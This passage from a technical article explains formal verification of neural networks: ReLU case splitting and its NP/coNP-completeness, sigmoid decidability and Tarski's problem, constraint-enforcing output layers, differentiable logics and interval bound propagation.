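differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere on the interval. The points xₖ are evenly spaced, with x₁ = a, xₙ₊₁ = b for n = N, and x₀ one step to the left of a. G is a network with a single hidden layer of N + 1 neurons.

If w is large, σ(w(x − xₖ)) is nearly a step from 0 to 1 at xₖ, so the network's graph resembles a staircase. At a given x, the network's output is roughly the sum of the heights of the steps to the left of x. That sum is f(x₁) + (f(x₂) − f(x₁)) + (f(x₃) − f(x₂)) + …, which cancels to the value of f at the last of those steps. The output still differs from f(x) because the sigmoids are not exactly 0 or 1 even far from their steps, and because f changes between one step and the next. Increasing w reduces the first error, and increasing N reduces the second.

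The Isabelle proof is about 1,350 lines long, and roughly two thirds of them bound these two errors case by case. A textbook might skip some of these cases, such as the one where σ is a step function. Every term in one of the sums can then be 0, so an argument that relies on a strict inequality between non-zero terms fails, and the case needs separate treatment.

The theorem only states that suitable N and w exist, but its proof contains a recipe for finding them. Bryant and colleagues apply it to

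f(x) = |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x)

on the interval from 0 to 1, with a permitted error of 0.01. The recipe gives N = 6,925 and w ≈ 61,237, though fewer neurons might be enough. All the weights come from values of f, so the recipe needs a function that somebody already knows. The theorem provides no information about a network whose weights came from training. For that, someone has to analyse those particular weights.

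### Splitting a ReLU network into linear cases

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The specification is that y never exceeds 1. A neuron is active if ReLU leaves its value unchanged and inactive if ReLU replaces it with 0. This gives four cases, and the output is an affine function in each.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Region | Output | Largest output |
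|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| inactive | active | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the last column come from linear programming, a standard method for maximising an affine function under affine inequalities. None exceeds 1, so the specification holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the limit were 0.9, the first case would produce a counterexample such as (1, 0.5), where y = 1.

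This procedure always ends with the right answer, even though equality of real numbers is undecidable when the numbers are given as programs. The solver only rearranges inequalities with rational coefficients, and fractions are as easy to compare as whole numbers. In the middle of the twentieth century, the logician Alfred Tarski proved the much stronger result that a computer can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for every" and "there is". Such statements about whole numbers are undecidable once multiplication is allowed alongside addition.

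With k neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases. A layer that computes ReLU(x₁), …, ReLU(xₖ) from inputs between −1 and 1 reaches this number, because each input can be positive or negative independently of the others. For 300 neurons, 2ᵏ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Often there are far fewer cases. If a single layer has only two inputs, each neuron switches along a line, and k lines divide the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 regions, so ten neurons give at most 56 cases instead of 1,024. A neuron that stays active for all permitted inputs also needs no split.

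### NP- and coNP-completeness

A single input can show that a network violates its specification, since anyone can run the network on it and check the output. The class NP consists of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check quickly. For ReLU networks, the question of whether some permitted input gives a forbidden output is in NP. If such an input exists, so does one whose coordinates are fractions short enough to serve as evidence, because each choice of which ReLUs are active gives a system of linear inequalities.

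The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. "Fast" here means that the running time is at most some polynomial in the size of the network. One way to prove this is to turn logical formulas into networks. Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" is then true exactly if

ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃) = 0.

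An input could also be a fraction such as 0.5. To exclude fractions, the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This quantity is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The specification forbids the output in which all these quantities are 0. A violating input exists if and only if some choice of true and false makes every clause true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete.

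Verifiers usually have to establish the opposite, that no permitted input gives a forbidden output, which is a coNP-complete problem. No single input can show that a network is safe. The table above is a proof for two neurons, but a table for 50 neurons could have about 10¹⁵ rows. If every safe network had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. So the robustness type from the first section probably has only extremely long members for some robust classifiers.

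Verification can be hard even for narrow networks if they have enough layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete for ReLU networks with four inputs and at most four neurons in any layer. Zhou and colleagues point out that computing a ReLU network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it magnifies a change in its input, is also NP-hard. Even approximating this constant is hard.

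NP-completeness does not imply any particular running time. Many researchers had long assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the clause problem grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported. OpenAI, quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), said this "re-opens questions" about how fast such tasks could become. The disproof does not directly speed up verification, because translating a network into clauses can greatly increase the number of variables. It also leaves open whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms.

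### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

The sigmoid has no straight pieces, so splitting its input range into finitely many cases never makes it affine. But the condition y = σ(x) is equivalent to

(eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ,

and a similar equation describes tanh. A question about a sigmoid network therefore becomes a statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. Tarski asked whether a computer can decide all statements of this kind. If it can, it can also verify sigmoid and tanh networks exactly.

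*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer et al., 2018) used this translation and proved that sigmoid networks with one hidden layer are decidable under certain conditions. The inputs of such a network occur only inside exponentials, so replacing eˣ (with x suitably scaled) with a new variable t leaves a polynomial formula, which Tarski's original method can handle. This fails with a second hidden layer, because the first layer's outputs also appear inside exponentials.

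The proof requires e raised to each bias in the hidden layer to be rational. Since e raised to any rational power except 0 is irrational, a network with rational biases meets this condition only if those biases are all 0. The proof can be extended to any network whose biases and input range endpoints are rational, because the exponential constants are then all powers of a single number, e^(1/D), for some whole number D. This number is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so a computer can determine whether such a polynomial equals 0 at e^(1/D) by checking whether all its coefficients are 0.

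*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) showed that a verifier able to decide every question about networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU neurons could also decide every statement in Tarski's problem. NLReLU is the function ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The proof uses neurons to express ordinary arithmetic.

1. **Logarithms.** A question can require a sigmoid neuron to output x, and the neuron's input must then be ln(x/(1 − x)). For a tanh neuron the input must be ½ ln((1 + x)/(1 − x)). If x is between 0 and 1, subtracting twice the second number from the first and adding NLReLU(x) gives ln x. For x = 0.5, this is 0 − 1.0986 + 0.4055 = −0.6931, which is ln 0.5. If x is greater than 1, NLReLU(x − 1) is already ln x.
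2. **Multiplication.** For positive numbers, c = ab is equivalent to ln c = ln a + ln b. Negative numbers and 0 need separate cases.
3. **Exponentials.** The condition ln y · (1 + x²) = 1 expresses the function y = e^(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had already proved that deciding statements about this function is enough to decide those about eˣ.

Together with the translation in the other direction, this makes the two problems equivalent. But the first step needs NLReLU. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons, Isac and colleagues prove only one direction, so verifying those networks could be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question were no.

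### Is Tarski's problem still open?

The problem appears to have still been open in November 2026. Adding certain functions to the theory of the real numbers is known to make it undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite such a result for the exponential and sine functions with the constants π and ln 2. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so undecidable statements about whole numbers can be written as statements about real numbers. The real exponential function doesn't oscillate, so it can't be used to define the whole numbers in this way.

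In the 1990s Macintyre and Wilkie proved that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true. *Revisiting the Conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, 2026) states the conjecture precisely: if none of the n complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then among these numbers and their exponentials there are at least n that are not linked by any polynomial equation with rational coefficients. Roughly, this means that exponentials satisfy only the algebraic equations that follow from known laws such as eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃeᵇ.

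To decide whether an expression with exponentials equals 0, a computer can calculate increasingly precise approximations while searching for an algebraic reason that it is 0. If the expression is not 0, the approximations eventually show this. If it is 0 and the conjecture is true, an algebraic reason exists for the search to find.

*On the Elementary Theory of the Real Exponential Field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a similar procedure for all of Tarski's statements. It proves that, if Schanuel's conjecture is true, a short description of the real exponential function settles every statement. The main axioms in this description are that the function is its own derivative and that every nonempty bounded set definable by a formula has a least upper bound. A computer can list the axioms' consequences until it reaches either the statement or its negation. The axioms are true whether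 or not the conjecture is, so the search never returns a wrong answer, but it may run forever if the conjecture is false.

*Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still describes the decidability of the real numbers with the exponential function as a conjecture, and D'Aquino and Eterović still assumed Schanuel's conjecture in November. This could change quickly, since AI systems solved many old problems in 2026. The logic results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) include Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers but not Tarski's problem, although the list is incomplete.

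### Allowing a small error

The hard cases occur when an output exactly touches its limit. A verifier can avoid these cases if it is allowed to be slightly wrong near the limit. Suppose a sigmoid network has one input between 0 and 1, and its output changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the input. The verifier must determine whether the output can reach 0.9, with a tolerance of 0.1.

The verifier computes the output at the 51 inputs 0, 0.02, 0.04, …, 1, with an error of at most 0.02 at each. Every other input is within 0.01 of one of these, so its output differs from the output at that input by at most 0.02.

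- If some estimate is at least 0.85, the output there is at least 0.83. The verifier reports that the output comes within 0.1 of the limit.
- If every estimate is below 0.85, the outputs at the 51 inputs are below 0.87, and all other outputs are below 0.89. The verifier reports that the output never reaches 0.9.

Whichever report the verifier gives is correct, and the verifier only has to compare fractions. If the largest output is 0.86, both reports are true and either may appear, as with the constructive choice between x < ε and x > 0. The method works for any number of inputs but soon becomes impractical as that number grows. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, a grid with the same spacing would have 51⁷⁸⁴ points, a number with more than 1,300 digits.

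Ivanov and colleagues call this sort of result δ-decidability, which roughly means that relaxing every condition by a small positive number δ makes the problem decidable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing the range of a network's outputs to within a given tolerance is NP-complete for a large class of activation functions, including ReLU and the sigmoid.

In November 2026, Bournez and colleagues proved a similar result for narrow networks. Their verifier must answer "yes" if some permitted input gives an output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. In between, either answer is acceptable. They call this robust verification, where "robust" refers to the tolerance, not to whether a label is stable. The problem is NP-complete for networks with at most six neurons per layer and any of the usual smooth activation functions, including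 sigmoid, tanh and GELU, which is common in transformers. The gap is mostly harmless for safety because a "no" guarantees that every output stays more than δ away from the forbidden region, and false alarms occur only for networks that come within 2δ of it.

If the checker is allowed a tolerance, verifying sigmoid networks is in the same complexity class as verifying ReLU networks. Tarski's problem matters only when the answer must be exact.

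### Applying the same network repeatedly

A network that steers a vehicle runs many times, and each output affects the next input. Bournez and colleagues study a simple version in which a ReLU network N turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four new ones, which become its next input. No layer of N has more than four neurons. They ask whether some starting point in a given region ever leads into a second region. The answer depends on how many steps are allowed.

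- If the limit is written as a row of strokes, so that 1,000 steps take 1,000 symbols, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is written in ordinary digits, a few symbols allow an enormous number of steps. The problem is then NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP except that checking the evidence may take exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-complete problem.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

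The proof builds networks that simulate Turing machines, the simple model of a computer that Turing used for the halting problem. Such a machine reads and writes symbols on an infinite tape, and the network has to store the tape in a few real numbers. Ordinary binary notation doesn't work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number, and the first digit jumps there. Bournez and colleagues use base 4 instead, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Numbers that start with the digit 1 then lie between 1/3 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 5/6 and 1. A continuous function can tell them apart, for example

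ReLU(3x − 1.5) − ReLU(3x − 2.5),

which is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second.

However, most points in the starting region do not represent a tape, and the network cannot first convert them into ones that do. By the connectedness argument, any continuous function from the region to valid tapes is constant. Instead, the network uses its fourth number to detect invalid digits. This number starts at 0 and rises permanently above 0 if the simulation reads one. The target region contains only points whose fourth number is 0, so a run that reads an invalid digit cannot reach it. With no limit on the number of steps, deciding whether the network reaches that region is equivalent to deciding whether the machine halts.

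This construction depends on exact numbers. Each new symbol that the machine reads from its original tape uses up another base-4 digit of the starting point, so an error of 4⁻²⁰ can affect the result after about 20 symbols. If a computer stores each of the four numbers in 32 bits, the network has at most 2¹²⁸ states. It must eventually repeat one, so in principle a program can determine everything the network will ever do. Finite precision removes undecidability, but it doesn't make verification easy. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks, whose numbers have only a few bits, is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

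## Building or training a constraint into the output values

Checking whether a trained network ever exceeds a limit is hard because the answer depends on the weights. For some limits, a programmer can avoid this problem by ending the network with a layer that produces only permitted values. The limit is then an invariant, like the output's shape, and can be proved without examining the weights.

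The permitted values form a refinement type, such as {y : Real | a ≤ y ≤ b}. In Lean, a member of this type is a number paired with a proof that it lies between a and b, so a layer with this output type has to supply both.

### Ranges, probabilities and equations

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, train a network to steer a gliding drone by moving its centre of mass. The network has one output, which can range from 0.181 to 0.193, so a suitable type is

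{y : Real | 0.181 ≤ y ≤ 0.193}.

A scaled sigmoid can guarantee that the output y stays between 0.181 and 0.193. If the rest of the network computes a number z, the last layer returns y = 0.181 + 0.012 · σ(z). The sigmoid σ(z) is always between 0 and 1, so y is always in the range. For z = 2, σ(z) is about 0.88 and y is about 0.1916. For a lower limit a and an upper limit b, the formula is y = a + (b − a) · σ(z). But the sigmoid is almost flat when z is far from 0, so training is slow if the right output is close to a limit.

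For probabilities, the type is

{p : Vect n Real | every pᵢ ≥ 0 and p₁ + … + pₙ = 1}.

Softmax guarantees this, at least before rounding, because it divides positive numbers by their sum.

Outputs that satisfy the linear equations Ay = b have the type {y : Vect n Real | Ay = b}. Suppose a plant divides 10 litres of water per second among three pipes, so y₁ + y₂ + y₃ = 10. The network can compute two unconstrained numbers, z₁ and z₂, and return (z₁, z₂, 10 − z₁ − z₂). In general, given one solution y₀ and a matrix N with AN = 0, the network can compute z and return y = y₀ + Nz. Then Ay = Ay₀ + ANz = b for every z.

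Another way is to let the network compute all the outputs and then correct them. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) does this for a distillation process with nine outputs and four linear equations. The correction is a single formula,

y = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aŷ − b),

where ŷ is the raw output. For the three pipes, it spreads the error evenly. A raw output of (5, 4, 4) adds up to 13, so the formula subtracts 1 from each flow and returns (4, 3, 3).

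### The nearest point of a convex region

Suppose a network sets the flows y₁ and y₂ of two pumps that share a supply of 10 litres per second. The flows must satisfy y₁ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ 0 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 10, which together define a triangle. The triangle is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A projection layer leaves the network's raw output unchanged if it is in the triangle and otherwise replaces it with the nearest point in the triangle. The result satisfies the constraints by definition.

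The raw output (8, 6) exceeds the supply by 4, and its nearest permitted point is (6, 4). For (12, 1), taking 1.5 from each flow gives (10.5, −0.5), which has the right total but a negative flow, so the nearest permitted point is the corner (10, 0).

A closed convex region contains exactly one point nearest to each raw output. If projection moves two raw outputs u and v to their nearest points p and q, then p and q are no further apart than u and v.

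1. The segment from p to q lies in the region, and no point on it is closer to u than p is. The directions from p to u and from p to q therefore form an angle of at least 90°, so (u − p) · (q − p) ≤ 0.
2. In the same way, (v − q) · (p − q) ≤ 0.
3. Adding these gives ‖p − q‖² ≤ (u − v) · (p − q), which is at most ‖u − v‖ ‖p − q‖. So ‖p − q‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖.

Projection is therefore continuous. It also can't make a prediction worse if the right answer satisfies the constraints, because it leaves the right answer where it is and cannot move the raw output farther from it. If the right answer is (5, 5), projection reduces the error of (8, 6) from 3.16 to 1.41. But if the supply is actually 15 and the right answer is (8, 6), projection replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

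Projection can hinder training at corners. Every raw output close to (12, 1) also projects to (10, 0), so the projection's derivative at (12, 1) is 0 and that example contributes nothing to the gradient.

### Computing the nearest point

*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds a permitted point by trying combinations of constraints. For each combination, the layer moves the raw output to the nearest point where those constraints hold with equality. It discards points that violate another constraint and returns the remaining point closest to the raw output. For (12, 1) there are six combinations.

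| Constraints that hold with equality | Point | Permitted | Distance from (12, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ + y₂ = 10 | (10.5, −0.5) | no | |
| y₁ = 0 | (0, 1) | yes | 12.00 |
| y₂ = 0 | (12, 0) | no | |
| y₁ + y₂ = 10 and y₁ = 0 | (0, 10) | yes | 15.00 |
| y₁ + y₂ = 10 and y₂ = 0 | (10, 0) | yes | 2.24 |
| y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0 | (0, 0) | yes | 12.04 |

CAffNet can also add a learned shift along the boundary, though the shift is 0 in this example. With m constraints there can be up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations, so the method suits problems with few constraints.

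Zhao and colleagues trained networks to solve small optimisation problems with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. They compared CAffNet with three alternatives: IPOPT, a conventional solver; a plain network trained with a penalty for violations; and HardNet, an earlier projection layer that isn't designed for so many constraints.

| Method | Average objective (lower is better) | Equations violated | Time for 1,000 problems |
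|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −0.349 | 0% | 25.7 s |
| Plain network | −0.176 | 100% | 0.001 s |
| HardNet | −0.318 | 99.98% | 0.002 s |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0% | 1.3 s |

The plain network's violations were small, at most about 0.03. CAffNet had none. It was about 20 times as fast as IPOPT but took about 1,100 times as long as the plain network. A version that tries fewer combinations produced the same results in 0.7 seconds. A transformer with the CAffNet layer also satisfied every constraint, but its average objective was −0.158, worse than the plain network's.

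With 50 inequalities there could be 10¹⁵ combinations. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) instead approaches the nearest point step by step, using a layer that alternates between satisfying the equations and satisfying the inequalities. However many steps it takes, the result satisfies the equations exactly but the inequalities only approximately. Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to 0.001. A guarantee for every input would need a bound on the remaining error, and the programmer could then tighten the limits by that amount.

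On problems with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, the objective was on average 0.35% worse than the conventional solver's. Solving 1,024 problems took 0.014 seconds on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor it took 0.096 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds for cvxpylayers, an older general-purpose layer. Training took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, and about 10 minutes with cvxpylayers.

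### Constraints that depend on the input

Some limits are the same for every input, such as the range of a motor. Others change with the situation, such as a safe speed near an obstacle. The layer then has a dependent function type,

(x : Input) -> {y : Vect n Real | A(x)y ≤ b(x)}.

A scaled sigmoid still works if its limits a(x) and b(x) are functions of the input. Projection also works if every input has at least one permitted output.

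However, the result can jump even if the coefficients vary continuously. Suppose the constraints are 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and x · y ≤ 0, and the raw output is always 1. For x ≤ 0, every y from 0 to 1 is permitted, so the layer returns 1. For x > 0, only y = 0 is permitted, so the layer returns 0. If the coefficients and raw output are continuous and, for every x, some output satisfies all the inequalities strictly (with < in place of ≤), then the nearest permitted point also varies continuously.

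CAffNet doesn't always return the nearest point, and Zhao and colleagues warn that its output can jump when two candidates are equally close. Its learned shift can also cause a jump at the boundary. For example, if the only constraint is y₂ ≤ 0 and the shift is (1, 0), the raw output (0, 0) is permitted and stays unchanged, but (0, 0.001) becomes (1, 0).

Zhao and colleagues also trained a controller to drive a simulated robot past three obstacles to a goal. The robot's safe speeds and turning rates depend on its position. CAffNet violated no constraints and came close to the goal, while the plain network and HardNet each violated 2.6% of the constraints and hit obstacles. However, CAffNet scored about twice as high as they did on a combined measure of distance from the goal and steering effort, where lower is better. When they added the layer only after training, the robot got stuck near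 an obstacle, so it matters that the network is trained with the layer in place.

### Permitted regions in separate pieces

A car that has to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right may have the constraint "y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 1". Moving each output to the nearest permitted value creates a jump at 0, since −0.01 goes to −1 and 0.01 goes to 1. By the same connectedness argument, no continuous layer can produce outputs in both pieces over a connected set of inputs. A constraint is easier to enforce continuously if the permitted region is in one piece, even if it isn't convex. For an L-shaped region, the nearest point can jump, but moving outside points straight towards a fixed point in the corner of the L until they reach the region is continuous.

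In *ShardNet*, Chung and Kousik (2026) allow the output to jump between permitted pieces. A second network estimates how far the raw output is from each piece, and the layer projects onto the one estimated to be closest. If the estimate is wrong, the output may move further than necessary, but it still lands in a permitted piece. In a test on a simple model of an object controlled by its acceleration, the controller always stayed within the verified safe region. Its loss was about a third of the loss from an earlier method that retrains a network until it is safe.

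Rules of the form "if the input is like this, then the output is in one of these pieces" can take a lot of computation to combine. *DisjunctiveNet* (Pal and Li, 2026) enforces them exactly by considering every way of choosing one piece per rule. Ten active rules with two pieces each give 1,024 combinations. The paper also describes a version that needs less computation and treats each rule separately, but its outputs can break the rules.

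### Turning a formula into a loss

Projection layers need a description of the permitted outputs for each input. Robustness can't be described this way because it compares outputs for different inputs. Training can push a network towards such a property without building it in. The training method repeats three steps many times.

1. Translate the condition on the output into a loss.
2. Use gradients to search the permitted inputs for one where this loss is high.
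3. Adjust the weights to reduce both the ordinary prediction loss and the loss at that input.

A differentiable logic is a set of rules for translating a logical formula into a loss. DL2, one of the best known, translates the basic parts of a formula as follows, where P and Q are the losses of two smaller formulas.

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b ("a is at most b") | max(0, a − b) |
| P and Q | P + Q |
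| P or Q | P · Q |

No loss is negative, so a sum of two losses is 0 only if both are 0. A product of two losses is 0 only if at least one of them is 0. The whole formula's loss is therefore 0 exactly when the formula is true.

Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, give the example 5 ≤ y ≤ 10, which becomes

max(0, 5 − y) + max(0, y − 10).

The loss is 0 for y = 7 and 2 for y = 12. With a product instead of a sum, it would be 0 for every y, because every number satisfies at least one of the two conditions. The overview table in Flinkow and colleagues' 2025 paper swaps the rules for "and" and "or". This is probably only a mistake in the table, since their training with DL2 worked.

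Other logics use truth values between 0 and 1. Gödel logic translates "and" as the minimum and "or" as the maximum. If two conditions have truth values of 0.2 and 0.6, their conjunction has a value of 0.2, and raising the second value to 0.9 doesn't change it. The training loss therefore doesn't reflect the improvement. DL2 adds the losses for the two conditions, so lowering either one lowers the total, a property called shadow-lifting.

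A loss of 0 at one input does not show that the loss is 0 at others, and the search for the worst input may miss it. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a logic sound if a low loss guarantees that the model satisfies the specification, and complete if a model that satisfies the specification has a low loss. To prove that a model satisfies the specification using a sound loss, one would still have to show that the loss is low for every permitted input, which is a verification problem.

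### What the Rocq formalisation proves

Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, defined seven differentiable logics in the proof assistant Rocq. Formulas have dependent types that record which connectives a logic supports. For example, DL2 has no general "not", so a DL2 formula containing one doesn't type-check. They reversed DL2's signs so that larger numbers are closer to true, and "a is at most b" becomes −max(a − b, 0).

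The formalisation establishes which laws each translation obeys. In DL2, grouping doesn't affect the value of a conjunction, and improving either part improves the whole, a property called shadow-lifting. But stating a condition twice doubles its loss, so how someone writes a specification can affect training. In Gödel logic, repetition makes no difference, but shadow-lifting fails. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no differentiable logic can have shadow-lifting and also be unaffected by both grouping and repetition. They also give inference rules for DL2 and prove them sound.

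The work exposed errors in earlier proofs on paper. In the researchers' own previous work, the fuzzy logics' comparisons did not always stay between 0 and 1 as intended. A published proof of shadow-lifting for another logic, STL, had left out cases and a step that needs l'Hôpital's rule, which they had to prove in Rocq. All these theorems are about the translation from formulas to numbers, and none shows that a trained network satisfies its specification.

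### The die-face experiment

Flinkow and colleagues' experiments use several measures that are easy to confuse.

- **Prediction accuracy** is the share of correct predictions on the test data.
- **Constraint accuracy** is the share of randomly chosen inputs, one near each test example, that satisfy the constraint.
- **Constraint security** is the same share for inputs chosen by a search for violations.
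- **Verified accuracy** is the share of test examples for which a verifier proves that the constraint holds throughout the surrounding region.

Training for robustness with DL2 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, raised constraint security from 0.5% to 92.4% and lowered prediction accuracy from 99.3% to 97.0%. For one of the drone's constraints, security rose from 0% to 95.3%, while the typical prediction error more than tripled. The security figures measure only how often the search failed to find a violation.

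DL2 makes that search harder. Once an input satisfies a ≤ b, its loss and gradient are both 0, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. Flinkow and Monahan replace max(0, a − b) with softplus, ln(1 + e^(a − b)), which always has a positive slope. If a is 2 less than b, softplus gives a loss of 0.13 with slope 0.12, while DL2 gives 0 for both. However, the softplus loss never reaches 0, even for a true formula. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) also proposes a logic with gradients that don't vanish.

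The test of the new logic used photographs of dice. The network must name the visible faces, and the constraint forbids it to name two opposite faces, since both can't be visible at once. A perturbation of 8/255 means each pixel may change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint security | Verified at 4/255 | Verified at 8/255 | Verified at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
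| No constraint | 85.8% | 5.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DL2 | 82.6% | 29.4% | 51.5% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| New logic | 78.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 91.2% |

At 8/255, verified accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, while prediction accuracy fell from 85.8% to 78.9%. The verifier ran out of time on one image for the unconstrained network, so that network's true verified accuracy could be slightly above 0%.

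"Verified accuracy" measures whether the constraint is verified to hold, not whether the labels are correct, so it can be 100% for a network that makes mistakes on the same images. *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks* (Flinkow, 2026) contains an earlier version of the table, which labels the column "VSat", for verified satisfaction. A network would score 100% if it always named the same wrong face or never named any face.

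Prediction accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks. The constraint figures all correspond to whole numbers of images in a test set of 68, but the prediction figures don't. They do match 350, 337 and 322 correct answers out of 408, or six yes-or-no answers per image. If the figures were calculated that way, a network that always answers "no" would score between 50% and 83%, depending on how many faces the photographs show. The 78.9% falls within that range, so it doesn't show that the network reads dice well.

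Training with a constraint does not always reduce accuracy. *Property-driven Machine Learning with Differentiable Logics* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2025) reported 91.3% prediction accuracy in an earlier run, both without a constraint and with the new logic. The verifier proved the constraint for all 66 images on which it finished.

This constraint could also be built into the network. The last layer could group the six faces into three opposite pairs and, for each pair, output the first face, the second face or neither. No image could then produce two opposite faces, whatever the weights. The guarantee would cover every photograph, not just small regions around the test images, and would need no verifier.

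## Proving bounds on outputs over a region of inputs

An output layer cannot guarantee robustness, so robustness must be proved for the trained weights. Bound propagation can do this without checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. It computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network can take on a region of inputs. The range may be wider than necessary, but if all of it meets the specification, so does every true output.

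### Intervals

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a smallest and a largest value for each number in the network. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₂ − x₁

y = 2 · ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁)

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
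|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 3 |
| z₂ | −1 | 1 |
| ReLU(z₁) | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU(z₂) | 0 | 1 |
| y | −3 | 2 |

The smallest z₂ is the smallest x₂ minus the largest x₁, which is 0 − 1 = −1. The largest y combines the largest ReLU(z₂) with the smallest ReLU(z₁), which gives 2 · 1 − 0 = 2. These few additions and multiplications prove that y never reaches 4 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

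The true maximum of y is 1, at the input (0, 1). The interval is too wide because it allows ReLU(z₂) to be 1 while ReLU(z₁) is 0. No input produces that combination, since ReLU(z₂) is 1 only at (0, 1), where ReLU(z₁) is also 1. Intervals contain no information about which values occur together.

An extreme case is a network whose output is the difference between two neurons that both compute ReLU(x). This output is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, interval propagation bounds each neuron's value by [0, 1] and so gives the range [−1, 1] for the output.

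The excess can also grow with depth. For example, each layer of a network might rotate the plane by 45°, with biases large enough to keep both neurons active. Each layer then makes the interval bounds √2 times wider, because they must enclose a rotated square in an upright box. After eight layers the original square is back in its starting orientation, but the bounds are (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide.

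### From one layer to the whole network

A proof assistant needs a reason to believe these ranges. Each operation f in the network has a rule f♯ that turns ranges for its inputs into a range for its output. The rule is sound if

whenever x₁ is in a₁, …, and xₖ is in aₖ, the value f(x₁, …, xₖ) is in f♯(a₁, …, aₖ).

For ReLU, the interval rule maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so l ≤ z ≤ u implies ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u). For a weighted sum, the rule computes the largest value using the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight.

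The whole network follows by induction.

1. The ranges for the inputs contain the inputs, because the specification says so.
2. Suppose that every range computed so far contains the corresponding value. The next operation uses some of these values. Its rule is sound, so the new range contains its output.
3. Every operation is reached in this way, so the last range contains the network's output.

This argument, which George and colleagues use in TorchLean, doesn't depend on the weights or the number of layers. Once Lean has a soundness proof for each operation, proving a fact about a particular network takes only a calculation. For robustness, the calculation must show that the original label's score minus each other score stays above 0. The general theorem then gives a member of the robustness type from the first section.

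### Affine bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps more information. It encloses each neuron between two affine functions instead of two numbers. If z ranges from l to u, and l is negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

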